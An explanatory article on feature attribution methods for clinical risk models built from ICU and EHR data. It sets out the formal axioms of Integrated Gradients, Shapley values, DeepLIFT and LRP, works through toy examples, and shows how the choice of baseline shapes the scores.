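# Feature Attribution for Clinical Sequence Models: Formal Properties and Faithfulness

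## What does a clinical sequence model read, and what is a feature attribution?

A clinical sequence model is a neural network that takes a patient's record over time (vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, diagnoses) and computes the risk of an event, such as death in hospital, sepsis or a cancer within three years. The output is a single number, which does not show which entries in the record produced it. Feature attribution methods give each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, for example how much the lactate level at 3 a.m. added to a predicted 30% risk of death. The meaning of a score depends on the model's inputs, and hospital data need a good deal of preparation before a network can use them.

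### Grids and event sequences

Papers in this field often use two freely accessible databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC and HiRID. MIMIC comes from a hospital in Boston. Its current edition holds more than 94,000 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), though many papers still use the older MIMIC-III. HiRID comes from the university hospital in Bern and covers almost 34,000 admissions from 2008 to 2016, with most bedside measurements recorded every two minutes (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*).

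HiRID stores its records as long tables in which each row holds one variable, one time and one value. A common way to turn such a table into model input is a grid in which each cell holds one variable at one time step. To build this grid, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, gather the rows into one column per clinical concept, delete physiologically impossible values, and divide each stay into 5-minute steps. Each cell keeps the last value recorded in its step, or stays empty if there was none. They then fill the gaps, encode categories as zeros and ones, and rescale the numerical variables. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, used the same benchmark with 231 variables. A full seven-day stay has 2,016 steps, so its grid has 465,696 cells. Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues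 (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, used a coarser grid with hourly steps and 40 variables, of which 8 came from bedside monitors, 26 came from the laboratory, and 6 were demographic or administrative.

The alternative is to keep the record as a list of events in time order. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes each event by a timestamp, a variable and a value, and the list has no entry for times when nobody measured anything. Models for long outpatient histories often drop the values and take only dated codes, such as those for diagnoses or drugs. In these sequences, each event receives a score, rather than each cell. Some models split an event into several tokens. ETHOS, which Yeo and colleagues mention, uses up to seven tokens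 for a single event, and their scores then have to be combined to measure the event's contribution.

### Values that nobody measured

Most cells of a clinical grid start out empty. Monitors record heart rate almost continuously, but doctors order blood tests only when they have a reason to. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues note that laboratory values may be unavailable for long stretches. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) found an average missing rate of 96% across the 99 variables they extracted from MIMIC-III, and 82% in PhysioNet 2012, a smaller intensive-care dataset.

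A network that reads a grid needs a number in every cell. Imputation means supplying one where none exists, usually either the variable's average over the training patients or the patient's own last measured value (forward-filling). Both make invented values look like real ones. To keep the difference visible, researchers can add a mask to the input, which holds a 1 where there was a measurement and a 0 where there was not, and often also the time since the previous measurement. Che and colleagues give a small example of a variable measured at uneven times. With forward-filling added, it looks like this:

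| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Measured value | 47 | 49 | – | 40 | – | 43 | 55 |
| Value after forward-filling | 47 | 49 | 49 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 55 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time since previous measurement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The pattern of gaps can help predict the outcome, a property that Che and colleagues call informative missingness. They compared several versions of one network on predicting death in MIMIC-III, scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. The AUC was 0.825 with forward-filling alone and 0.838 with gaps filled by averages and the mask and time intervals added as inputs. Their own design, GRU-D, which also lets old values fade towards the average at a learned rate, reached 0.853. On PhysioNet 2012, however, the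 extra inputs alone made no difference, and only GRU-D improved on the simpler versions.

This matters because attribution methods score whatever inputs the network received. On a 5-minute grid, one lactate result carried forward for six hours fills 72 cells, and its attribution may be spread over all of them. If the mask is an input, it can receive a score too. A high score on the mask concerns a doctor's decision to order the test rather than the state of the patient's blood.

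### From record to risk

A recurrent network works through the record one time step after another. It carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises everything up to the present step, and at each step it combines the old state with the new measurements. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the combination is

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here h_{t−1} is the old state, h̃_t is a candidate for the new one, and z_t is the update gate, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). A gate value of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old entry and takes 10% from the candidate. The network computes the gate from the current measurements and the old state, so a sudden fall in blood pressure can raise its values. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The long short-term memory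 network (LSTM) also uses gates, but it keeps a separate memory beside the hidden state, with gates for erasing, writing and reading that memory. In both designs a final layer computes the risk from the last hidden state, so a measurement from the first hour can affect the risk only through the hidden states in between.

A transformer processes the whole record at once. For example, the model in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) takes a sequence of coded events. It looks up a learned vector for each code and adjusts that vector for the date of the event and the patient's age. An attention layer then compares every event with every other one. For each event, it computes weights that sum to one and uses them to average vectors from the whole sequence, so the vector for a diabetes code can include information from an insulin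 prescription years later. A pooling step combines the results into one vector, and a final layer computes the risk from it.

Neither design has clearly outperformed the other on hospital data, so anyone who wants to explain clinical models will encounter both. Yèche and colleagues used the first 24 hours of each stay in HiRID to predict death and obtained AUCs of 0.900 for the GRU, 0.903 for the LSTM and 0.908 for the transformer. The differences between these models were about as large as the differences between training runs.

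The models also differ in when they predict. The mortality model of Yèche and colleagues makes one prediction per stay. Their circulatory failure model predicts every five minutes whether a patient who is not in failure will enter it within the next 12 hours. (The first study on HiRID, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), used 8 hours.) The mortality task has 10,525 training examples and the circulatory task has 14.12 million. A recurrent network can make repeated predictions without modification because it has a hidden state at every step. A transformer needs a causal mask, which is separate from the mask for missing values. Yadav and Subbian set the attention scores for all future steps to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so a prediction at noon cannot use a blood test from the afternoon. Each prediction has its own attribution map, so one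 stay can have up to 2,016 maps, and neighbouring maps can differ.

### Scores, baselines and outputs

For a grid, a feature attribution is a second grid of the same shape, with a score in each cell. A positive score usually means that the cell raised the prediction, and a negative score that the cell lowered it. Many methods measure this change relative to a baseline, a reference input such as a patient whose every variable is at its average. The scores then divide up the difference between the prediction for the actual patient and the prediction for the baseline. Most of the formal properties that theorists require of attributions concern how the scores divide this difference.

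A toy model shows why the division is not obvious. Let f(a, b) = a·b², with a = 2 and b = 3, so the output is 18. At a baseline of a = 0 and b = 0 the output is 0, which leaves 18 to divide between the two inputs. Setting either input to zero removes all 18, so the two separate effects add up to 36. A method whose scores must total 18 therefore needs a rule for splitting the joint effect of a and b. If the baseline is a = 1 and b = 1 instead, the total to explain is 17, and the split changes too.

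Most risk models first compute an unbounded score, the logit, and then convert it to a probability p with the sigmoid function. The logit is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An attribution can explain either number, and for rare outcomes the two explanations can look very different. Suppose a patient starts at 4% risk, roughly the share of positive time points in HiRID's circulatory task, and a high lactate and a low blood pressure each add exactly 1 to the logit. Whichever finding is added first raises the risk to about 10%, and the other raises it to about 24%. The two findings get equal credit on the logit scale, but on the probability scale the first gets about 6 percentage points and the second about 13.

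The sigmoid is also flat when the risk is near zero. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but 0.038 at 4%. At a single point, this slope scales the gradient for every cell by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the cells. A method that averages gradients over many points between baseline and patient gives extra weight to the points where the sigmoid is steep, which can change the ranking. For rare outcomes, the logit is usually easier to work with, although clinicians see the probability.

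Feature attribution methods fall into three main families. Gradient-based methods, of which Integrated Gradients is the best known, measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. Propagation-based methods work backward from the output, dividing it among the neurons in each layer until they reach the inputs. Shapley-based methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They compare the output with and without a given input and average the difference over the possible combinations of the other inputs.

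### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what clinicians would expect. Readers can easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness. *TIMING* (2025), which adapts Integrated Gradients to time series, includes examples of MIMIC-III patients whose deaths the model predicted correctly. Lactate comes out as the most important variable, which is evidence of plausibility because the medical literature strongly links raised lactate to mortality.

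Suppose a model relies mostly on the lactate mask, because doctors order the test for patients who worry them. Such a model is plausible, since Che and colleagues found that how often a variable was missing correlated with death in their MIMIC-III data. An attribution that ranked the lactate value first would look right to any intensive-care doctor but would be wrong about this model. The same doctor might well mistake the faithful attribution, which ranks the mask first, for a bug.

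Yeo and colleagues measure faithfulness and plausibility separately, because an attribution can have one without the other. To measure faithfulness, they remove the highest-scored events from the input and record how much the prediction changes. To measure plausibility, they check whether the highest-scored cells coincide with values that count as severe under SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure.

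### A typical use: codes that predict pancreatic cancer

Zheng and colleagues trained their transformer on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which included 19,426 cases of pancreatic cancer among about 15.9 million patients. The model estimates the risk of a diagnosis within several periods, from 3 to 60 months. To keep it from relying on obvious late symptoms, Zheng and colleagues removed all codes from the last three months before diagnosis. For the 36-month period, the AUC was 0.822 with diagnoses and medications and 0.789 with diagnoses alone.

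They then asked which codes drove the high predictions. Integrated Gradients explains one patient at a time, so to get a general list they took the 1,000 sequences with the highest predicted risk (and, for the other end of the scale, the 1,000 with the lowest), scored every code in each sequence, and marked the top 10%. They ranked each code by how often it landed in the top 10% relative to how often it occurred, so that common codes wouldn't lead the list just for being common. For example, a code that appears 50 times and makes the top 10% 40 times ranks above one that appears 900 times and makes it 300 times.

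High blood pressure, diabetes and disorders of fat metabolism are the top three diagnoses, and acute pancreatitis is fourth. Lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, ranks first among the medications, and metformin, a diabetes drug, ranks fifth. Zheng and colleagues advise caution because each score measures a code's influence in the context of the other codes in the record. They think the drugs are probably markers of underlying disease, not causes of cancer. Their description of the method refers only to the "model output", so it is unclear whether the scores explain the probability or the logit.

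Zheng and colleagues defend the list by noting that most of its entries have known links to pancreatic cancer or to chronic inflammation. These links again make the list plausible, but metformin is an example of how little plausibility can establish. The drug ranks among the strongest predictors in high-risk patients, even though Zheng and colleagues cite research that associates it with a lower risk of this cancer. They explain the high rank by the diabetes that metformin treats. That may well be right, but a low rank would have been just as easy to explain.

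## Which formal properties are attributions asked to satisfy?

As the case of metformin shows, a plausible list of risk factors is weak evidence that the method behind it works. Experiments on the model are also hard to interpret. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered the usual tests, such as altering the top-scored inputs and measuring how the prediction changes. They found no test that could separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or a side effect of feeding it unnatural inputs. They therefore started from axioms, formal properties that a method should have for every model and every input.

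Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method. The proof uses no patient data, and the theorem holds for a network with random weights as well as for a well-trained sepsis model. A single counterexample would refute a claim of this kind.

In the formulas below, F is the model, x the patient's input, x′ the baseline, and φ_i the score of input i.

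### Completeness

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the prediction:

Σ φ_i = F(x) − F(x′)

One property requires the attribution scores to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline prediction, which rules out methods whose scores total less or more than this difference. If a patient's predicted risk is 24% and the baseline risk is 4%, the scores must total 20 percentage points, so a feature with a score of 5 points accounts for a quarter of the rise.

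Gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output in that input, fails this test on the toy model f(a, b) = a·b². At a = 2 and b = 3, the slopes are b² = 9 and 2ab = 12, so the scores are 2 × 9 = 18 for a and 3 × 12 = 36 for b. They total 54, but the output is 18 above its value at the zero baseline. The total is three times too large because the function is cubic overall, meaning that doubling both inputs multiplies the output by eight.

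For a linear model with a zero baseline, the total is correct. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) prove in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values in that case. (DeepLIFT is a propagation-based method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline.) The choice between these methods therefore matters only for nonlinear models, which include every network described so far.

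Completeness is also called efficiency in game theory, summation to delta in the DeepLIFT literature, and local accuracy in SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity (a) concerns an input that changes the prediction on its own:

If x and x′ differ only in input i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then φ_i ≠ 0.

The plain gradient breaks this axiom wherever the model levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x′ = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of zero. Similarly, if a risk model stops responding to lactate above 4 mmol/L, its gradient is zero at a lactate of 8.

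Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity (a) as a consequence of completeness. This holds only if unchanged inputs get a score of zero, because otherwise a method could give all the credit to an unchanged input. SHAP's axioms call this requirement missingness, which is unrelated to the informative missingness of clinical data. Integrated Gradients meets it by multiplying each score by x_i − x′_i. If the baseline is an average patient, a cell filled with the average therefore gets exactly zero.

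Sensitivity (b) concerns inputs that the model ignores:

If F does not depend on input i, then φ_i = 0.

If a model's output never changes with the patient's bed number, the attribution method must assign the bed number zero attribution. Some papers call this property dummy or null player.

### Implementation invariance

Two networks can be wired differently and still compute the same function. Implementation invariance requires their attributions to match:

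If F(x) = G(x) for every x, then φ_i(F) = φ_i(G) for every i.

Sundararajan and colleagues show with a pair of small networks that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another propagation-based method, break this rule:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. Both networks output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at the zero baseline.

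In F, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the sum inside the outer ReLU, which rises from −1 to 1. The output rises only half as much, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions to 1.5 and −0.5. G subtracts 1 from x₁ inside its first ReLU, so the inputs contribute 2 and −1. The sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the scores stay at 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the slopes of the function they both compute. Training could produce either network, depending on its random starting point.

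A method that breaks implementation invariance can break other axioms as a result. For example, a network that computes x₃ + F − G outputs x₃, because F and G cancel, so sensitivity (b) requires scores of zero for x₁ and x₂. DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The axiom is supposed to hold for every network, including contrived ones like this.

### Linearity and symmetry

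Linearity concerns models built by adding others together:

φ_i(αF + βG) = α·φ_i(F) + β·φ_i(G)

Linearity, called additivity in game theory, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. For example, if a hospital averages the outputs of a GRU and a transformer, averaging their attributions gives the attributions for the combined model. The axiom rules out some common ways of cleaning up an attribution map, such as dropping the minus signs or rescaling every map so that its top score is 1.

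Symmetry, or anonymity, prevents a method from favouring one of two equivalent inputs:

If swapping inputs i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then φ_i = φ_j.

For the earlier patient, high lactate and low blood pressure had equal effects on the logit, but adding them one after the other gave them about 6 and 13 percentage points. If the model codes both findings as 0 or 1, symmetry requires about 10 points for each. DeepLIFT can also violate symmetry. If the network for x₃ + F − G has a fourth input, x₄, that also equals 3 but is not connected to any neuron, the function depends on neither x₁ nor x₄, yet DeepLIFT attributes −0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₄.

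The symmetry axiom for Shapley values is a different condition with the same name. It requires two inputs to have equal Shapley values if adding either one to any set of other known inputs has the same effect on the model's output. The toy model a·b² is not a symmetric function, so the definition above places no constraint on it. With a zero baseline, however, the output stays at 0 until both a and b are known, so their Shapley values must be equal.

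### Consistency

The consistency axiom in SHAP compares two models. Let v_F(S) be the output of a model F when only the inputs in the set S are known.

If v_G(S ∪ {i}) − v_G(S) ≥ v_F(S ∪ {i}) − v_F(S) for every set S without i, then φ_i(G) ≥ φ_i(F).

If revealing the lactate level changes a retrained model's output at least as much as it changed the original model's, whichever other inputs are already known, then lactate's score must not fall. Sarpong and Commey note that a common importance measure for decision trees, based on how much each split improves the fit, fails this test.

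If two models agree on every v(S), consistency requires their scores to be equal, because the inequality holds in both directions. The functions a·b² and 1.5·a²·b both give 18 at (2, 3) and 0 whenever either input is 0, so with a zero baseline they must receive the same scores. Gradient times input gives a and b scores of 18 and 36 for the first function, and 36 and 18 for the second. Integrated Gradients also gives the two functions different scores, because its scores depend on the slopes between the baseline and the patient. It's debatable whether this counts against Integrated Gradients, since the functions do respond differently to a and b along that path.

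Ancona and colleagues add continuity, which requires nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical scores. The plain gradient of a ReLU network violates this property too, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1 in the example under sensitivity.

### Conservation in relevance propagation

In LRP, each neuron's share of the output is its relevance, and conservation requires the total to stay the same from one layer to the next:

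Σ R_i (lower layer) = Σ R_j (upper layer)

Conservation and completeness require the same total only if the model's output at the baseline is zero. LRP has no explicit baseline, and its scores total F(x), whereas completeness requires a total of F(x) − F(x′). Ancona and colleagues nevertheless list conservation as another name for completeness, and Sarpong and Commey write that it implies completeness. For the patient above, the logit is about −3.2 at the baseline risk of 4% and −1.2 at 24%. Scores that satisfy completeness total 2.0, while LRP scores total −1.2, which is negative even though the patient's risk is six times the baseline.

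Bias terms cause a further difference. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs, like the −1 in the networks F and G. If the bias counts as a contributor, it is assigned part of the relevance, and that part never reaches the inputs. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, LRP then assigns 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias. These three values sum to the output of 1, but the values for the two inputs sum to 2.

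The formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey leaves the bias out and divides all the relevance among the neurons. The input scores then total 1, as they should, but F gets 1.5 and −0.5 while G gets 2 and −1, the same mismatch as with DeepLIFT. With the bias included, both networks get 3 and −1, but these scores total 2. In this example, each way of treating the bias satisfies one axiom and violates another.

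### Which methods satisfy which axioms

The table applies these definitions to six methods. The first row gives the conditions for the whole column.

| | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | DeepLIFT | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | signs kept | zero baseline | exact integral; slopes exist along the path | all combinations; unknown inputs take baseline values | Rescale rule (as in the example above); no products of neurons | relevance shared in proportion to contributions |
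| Completeness | no | in special cases, such as linear models | yes | yes | yes | only if F(x′) = 0 and biases take no share |
| Sensitivity (a) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | as for completeness, and only with a zero baseline |
| Sensitivity (b) | yes | yes | yes | yes | only guaranteed if no connection leads from the input to the output | not in general |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | not in general |
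| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | if the combined network contains both originals unchanged | same as DeepLIFT |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | only guaranteed if the network treats both inputs alike | not in general |
| Consistency | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Some entries differ from those of Sarpong and Commey. One of their tables lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation invariant, though another marks the property as conditional. The networks F and G are a counterexample to the first table's entry. They also list DeepLIFT as satisfying sensitivity (b) and symmetry without conditions. They leave symmetry blank for the gradient, but the gradient satisfies it, because a function that is symmetric in two inputs has equal slopes in them whenever the inputs are equal.

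The conditions can fail in practice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Because x₁ and x₂ are equal everywhere on the straight line between these points, the partial derivatives are undefined there and Integrated Gradients has no value. The condition on DeepLIFT matters more for clinical models, since the gates of a GRU and the attention layers of a transformer multiply neuron activations together.

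### Why clinical papers cite axioms

Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*, studied 3,890 patients in MIMIC-IV who had received a new heart valve. They trained a transformer to predict, when a patient first left intensive care, whether that patient would return during the same hospital stay. This happened to 447 patients, and the model reached an AUC of 0.87. To find out which inputs the model relied on, they chose Integrated Gradients because it satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance.

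This argument is appealing because nobody has a list of the entries the transformer actually used, so the scores cannot be checked against one. The theorems are already proved, and they apply to new models and patient groups without another experiment.

Still, the two axioms only narrow the choice of method. Sensitivity excludes the plain gradient and implementation invariance excludes DeepLIFT, but Shapley values satisfy both. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that further axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that counterexamples to this claim have since been found.

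Blattmann and colleagues used SHAP for a different model, a set of decision trees that received only the number of times each entry occurred. SHAP assigned almost no importance to bedside monitoring in the tree model, while Integrated Gradients assigned it substantially more in the transformer. Blattmann and colleagues suggest that monitoring is informative mainly through trends, which counts don't capture. This is reasonable, but the model, its inputs and the attribution method all changed at once, and they also warn against comparing magnitudes across methods. The axioms can't be used to tell which change was responsible, because they would hold whichever one it was.

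## What does Integrated Gradients guarantee, and what does the baseline decide?

Blattmann and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because of the axioms it satisfies. These axioms hold for any baseline the analyst picks, but changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

Integrated Gradients addresses a weakness of the plain gradient, which fails when a model's output has levelled off, or saturated. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, which correctly describes the effect of a small change in x but misses the earlier rise.

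Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

### The formula and its proof

For input i, the score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the patient's values. All inputs change together, so at α = 0.5 every cell of the grid is halfway between its baseline value and the patient's value.

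Completeness follows in two steps. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the prediction at fraction α. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the scores, so that sum equals F(x) − F(x′).

For the toy model f(a, b) = a·b² with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the path is a = 2α and b = 3α. The slope in a is b² = 9α², which averages 3 over the path, so a's attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The slope in b is 2ab = 12α², which averages 4, so b's attribution is 3 × 4 = 12. The total is 18, which equals f(2, 3) − f(0, 0), as required. The one-to-two split matches the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that for any product of powers with a zero baseline, each input's share of the total is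 its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

For the proof of completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0, not 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input (Lipschitz continuity), provided that slopes exist at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks meet the first requirement and usually the second. A standard GRU meets both, since it is built from sigmoid and tanh functions and has slopes everywhere.

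Completeness does not make the scores stable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that in networks with ReLU or max functions, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the scores. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, all the credit goes to x₁ at (1, 0.99) but to x₂ at (0.99, 1). This could matter for clinical models that use max pooling over time. If the model's gradient changes gradually with the input, as in a GRU, the scores do too.

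### Is the straight line the only choice?

A path method integrates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is one of many possible paths, and all of them satisfy completeness, but they give different scores. In the toy model, if a rises from 0 to 2 before b changes, the output doesn't change until b rises, so a scores 0 and b scores 18. If b rises first, the scores are reversed.

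Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims to support using a straight-line path. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, with an exception for methods that average over several paths, which include Shapley values. Later work found a gap in each claim.

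The claim about path methods came from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, the problem of dividing a joint bill among the people who caused it. As Lundstrom and colleagues explain, a bill never falls when somebody orders more, and nobody pays a negative share. Friedman's theorem assumes both, and it covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. A risk model's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores have to be allowed, and then nothing excludes a path on which an input overshoots its final value. In the toy model, if a goes from 0 to 4, then b from 0 to 3, and then a back to 2, b scores 36 and a scores −18. All four axioms hold, yet a has a negative score in a model where raising a never lowers the output.

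Lundstrom and colleagues close this gap with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from baseline to patient. Every method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is an average over monotone paths. This restores Friedman's result, but Shapley values and many other averages still satisfy these axioms.

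The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values in the patient and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. The example refutes the theorem as stated, though they call it artificial and would not give up straight lines without a justification.

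Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four characterisations that do single out Integrated Gradients. Each compares it with a certain class of methods and assumes certain axioms in advance:

| Methods compared | Axioms assumed |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow a single monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
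| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth (analytic) models | shares in proportion to exponents, continuity when polynomials approximate the model |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units does not change the attribution scores. For example, temperature must get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided the model and the baseline are converted too. This requirement excludes the curves of Lerma and Lucas because it forces the path to have the same shape for every patient.

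If a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value. This is natural for investors who pay into one fund, but less so for a heart rate and a lactate level. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible in cost sharing. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the model's slope is steeper for one input than for another all the way from the baseline to the patient's values, the first input gets at least as high a score per unit of change. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because someone who doubts that slopes measure importance has no reason to accept the axiom.

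A supporter of Shapley values can therefore reject at least one assumption in every row. In the first row, that assumption is the restriction to a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, the input that limits it, while Shapley values assign half to each input. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

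The choice of path matters only where inputs interact. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and sensitivity (b) determine the scores of any model that depends on only one input. Adding linearity extends this to sums of such models. If the logit is a sum of separate curves for lactate, age and so on, lactate's score must be the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the height at the baseline value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive. In these models, the baseline still affects the scores even though every path gives the same result.

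### One prediction, several baselines

None of the theorems specifies a baseline. For the same toy prediction of 18, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4.33 | 12.67 | 17 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| (4, 3) | 36 | −18 | 0 | −18 |

With baseline (0, 3), b already has its final value, so the factor x_i − x′_i is zero and b scores 0 however strongly the model depends on it. With baseline (4, 3), the score of a is negative because the patient's a is lower than the baseline's. All five rows satisfy every axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies. Their scores differ because each row compares the input with a different baseline.

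Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a prediction close to zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. But Lundstrom and colleagues note that black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, which is a problem when the object itself is black, such as a blackbird. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which also studies image networks, treats the baseline as a setting that carries implicit assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing.

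The advice to choose a baseline with a prediction near zero makes sense for probabilities but not for logits, because a logit of zero corresponds to a risk of 50%. In a mortality model, an analyst who applied this advice to the logit would compare every patient with someone at high risk of death.

### Baselines for a patient's grid

Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros input and the population average as common baselines. For clinical grids the two are often the same, because standardisation sets each variable's training average to zero. An all-zeros input then represents the average patient, who in intensive care is seriously ill.

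Suppose the average lactate in the training data is 2.5 mmol/L, a healthy person's is 1.0, and the model's predicted risk rises with lactate. If a patient's lactate is 1.8, it gets a negative score against the average baseline and a positive score against the healthy one. Both scores are correct, since the first helps explain why the patient's risk differs from a typical ward patient's and the second why it differs from a healthy person's. A doctor who sees only a heatmap of the scores can't tell which baseline was used.

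Few people in intensive care have normal values for every variable, so the training data contain almost no records like the healthy reference, and the network's output for it is unreliable. Completeness makes the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the patient and this unreliable output.

When an input is coded as 0 or 1, the baseline determines which patients can get a nonzero score for it. If 1 means that a patient is on a ventilator and the baseline is 0, patients without a ventilator always score zero for ventilation, even if the model lowers their risk because they breathe unaided. If the analyst reverses the code but leaves the baseline at 0, ventilated patients always score zero instead. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this because it applies only when the analyst also converts the baseline.

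The mask for missing values is also an input of this kind. Consider a small model in which m is the mask for lactate (1 if measured) and v is the standardised lactate value:

logit = −3 + m + 0.5·m·v

For a patient with a measured lactate two standard deviations above average, m = 1 and v = 2, so the logit is −1. There are two obvious baselines:

| Baseline | Logit at baseline | Score of the mask | Score of the value |
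|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured lactate (m = 0, v = 0) | −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody measured it and it was average (m = 1, v = 0) | −2 | 0 | 1 |

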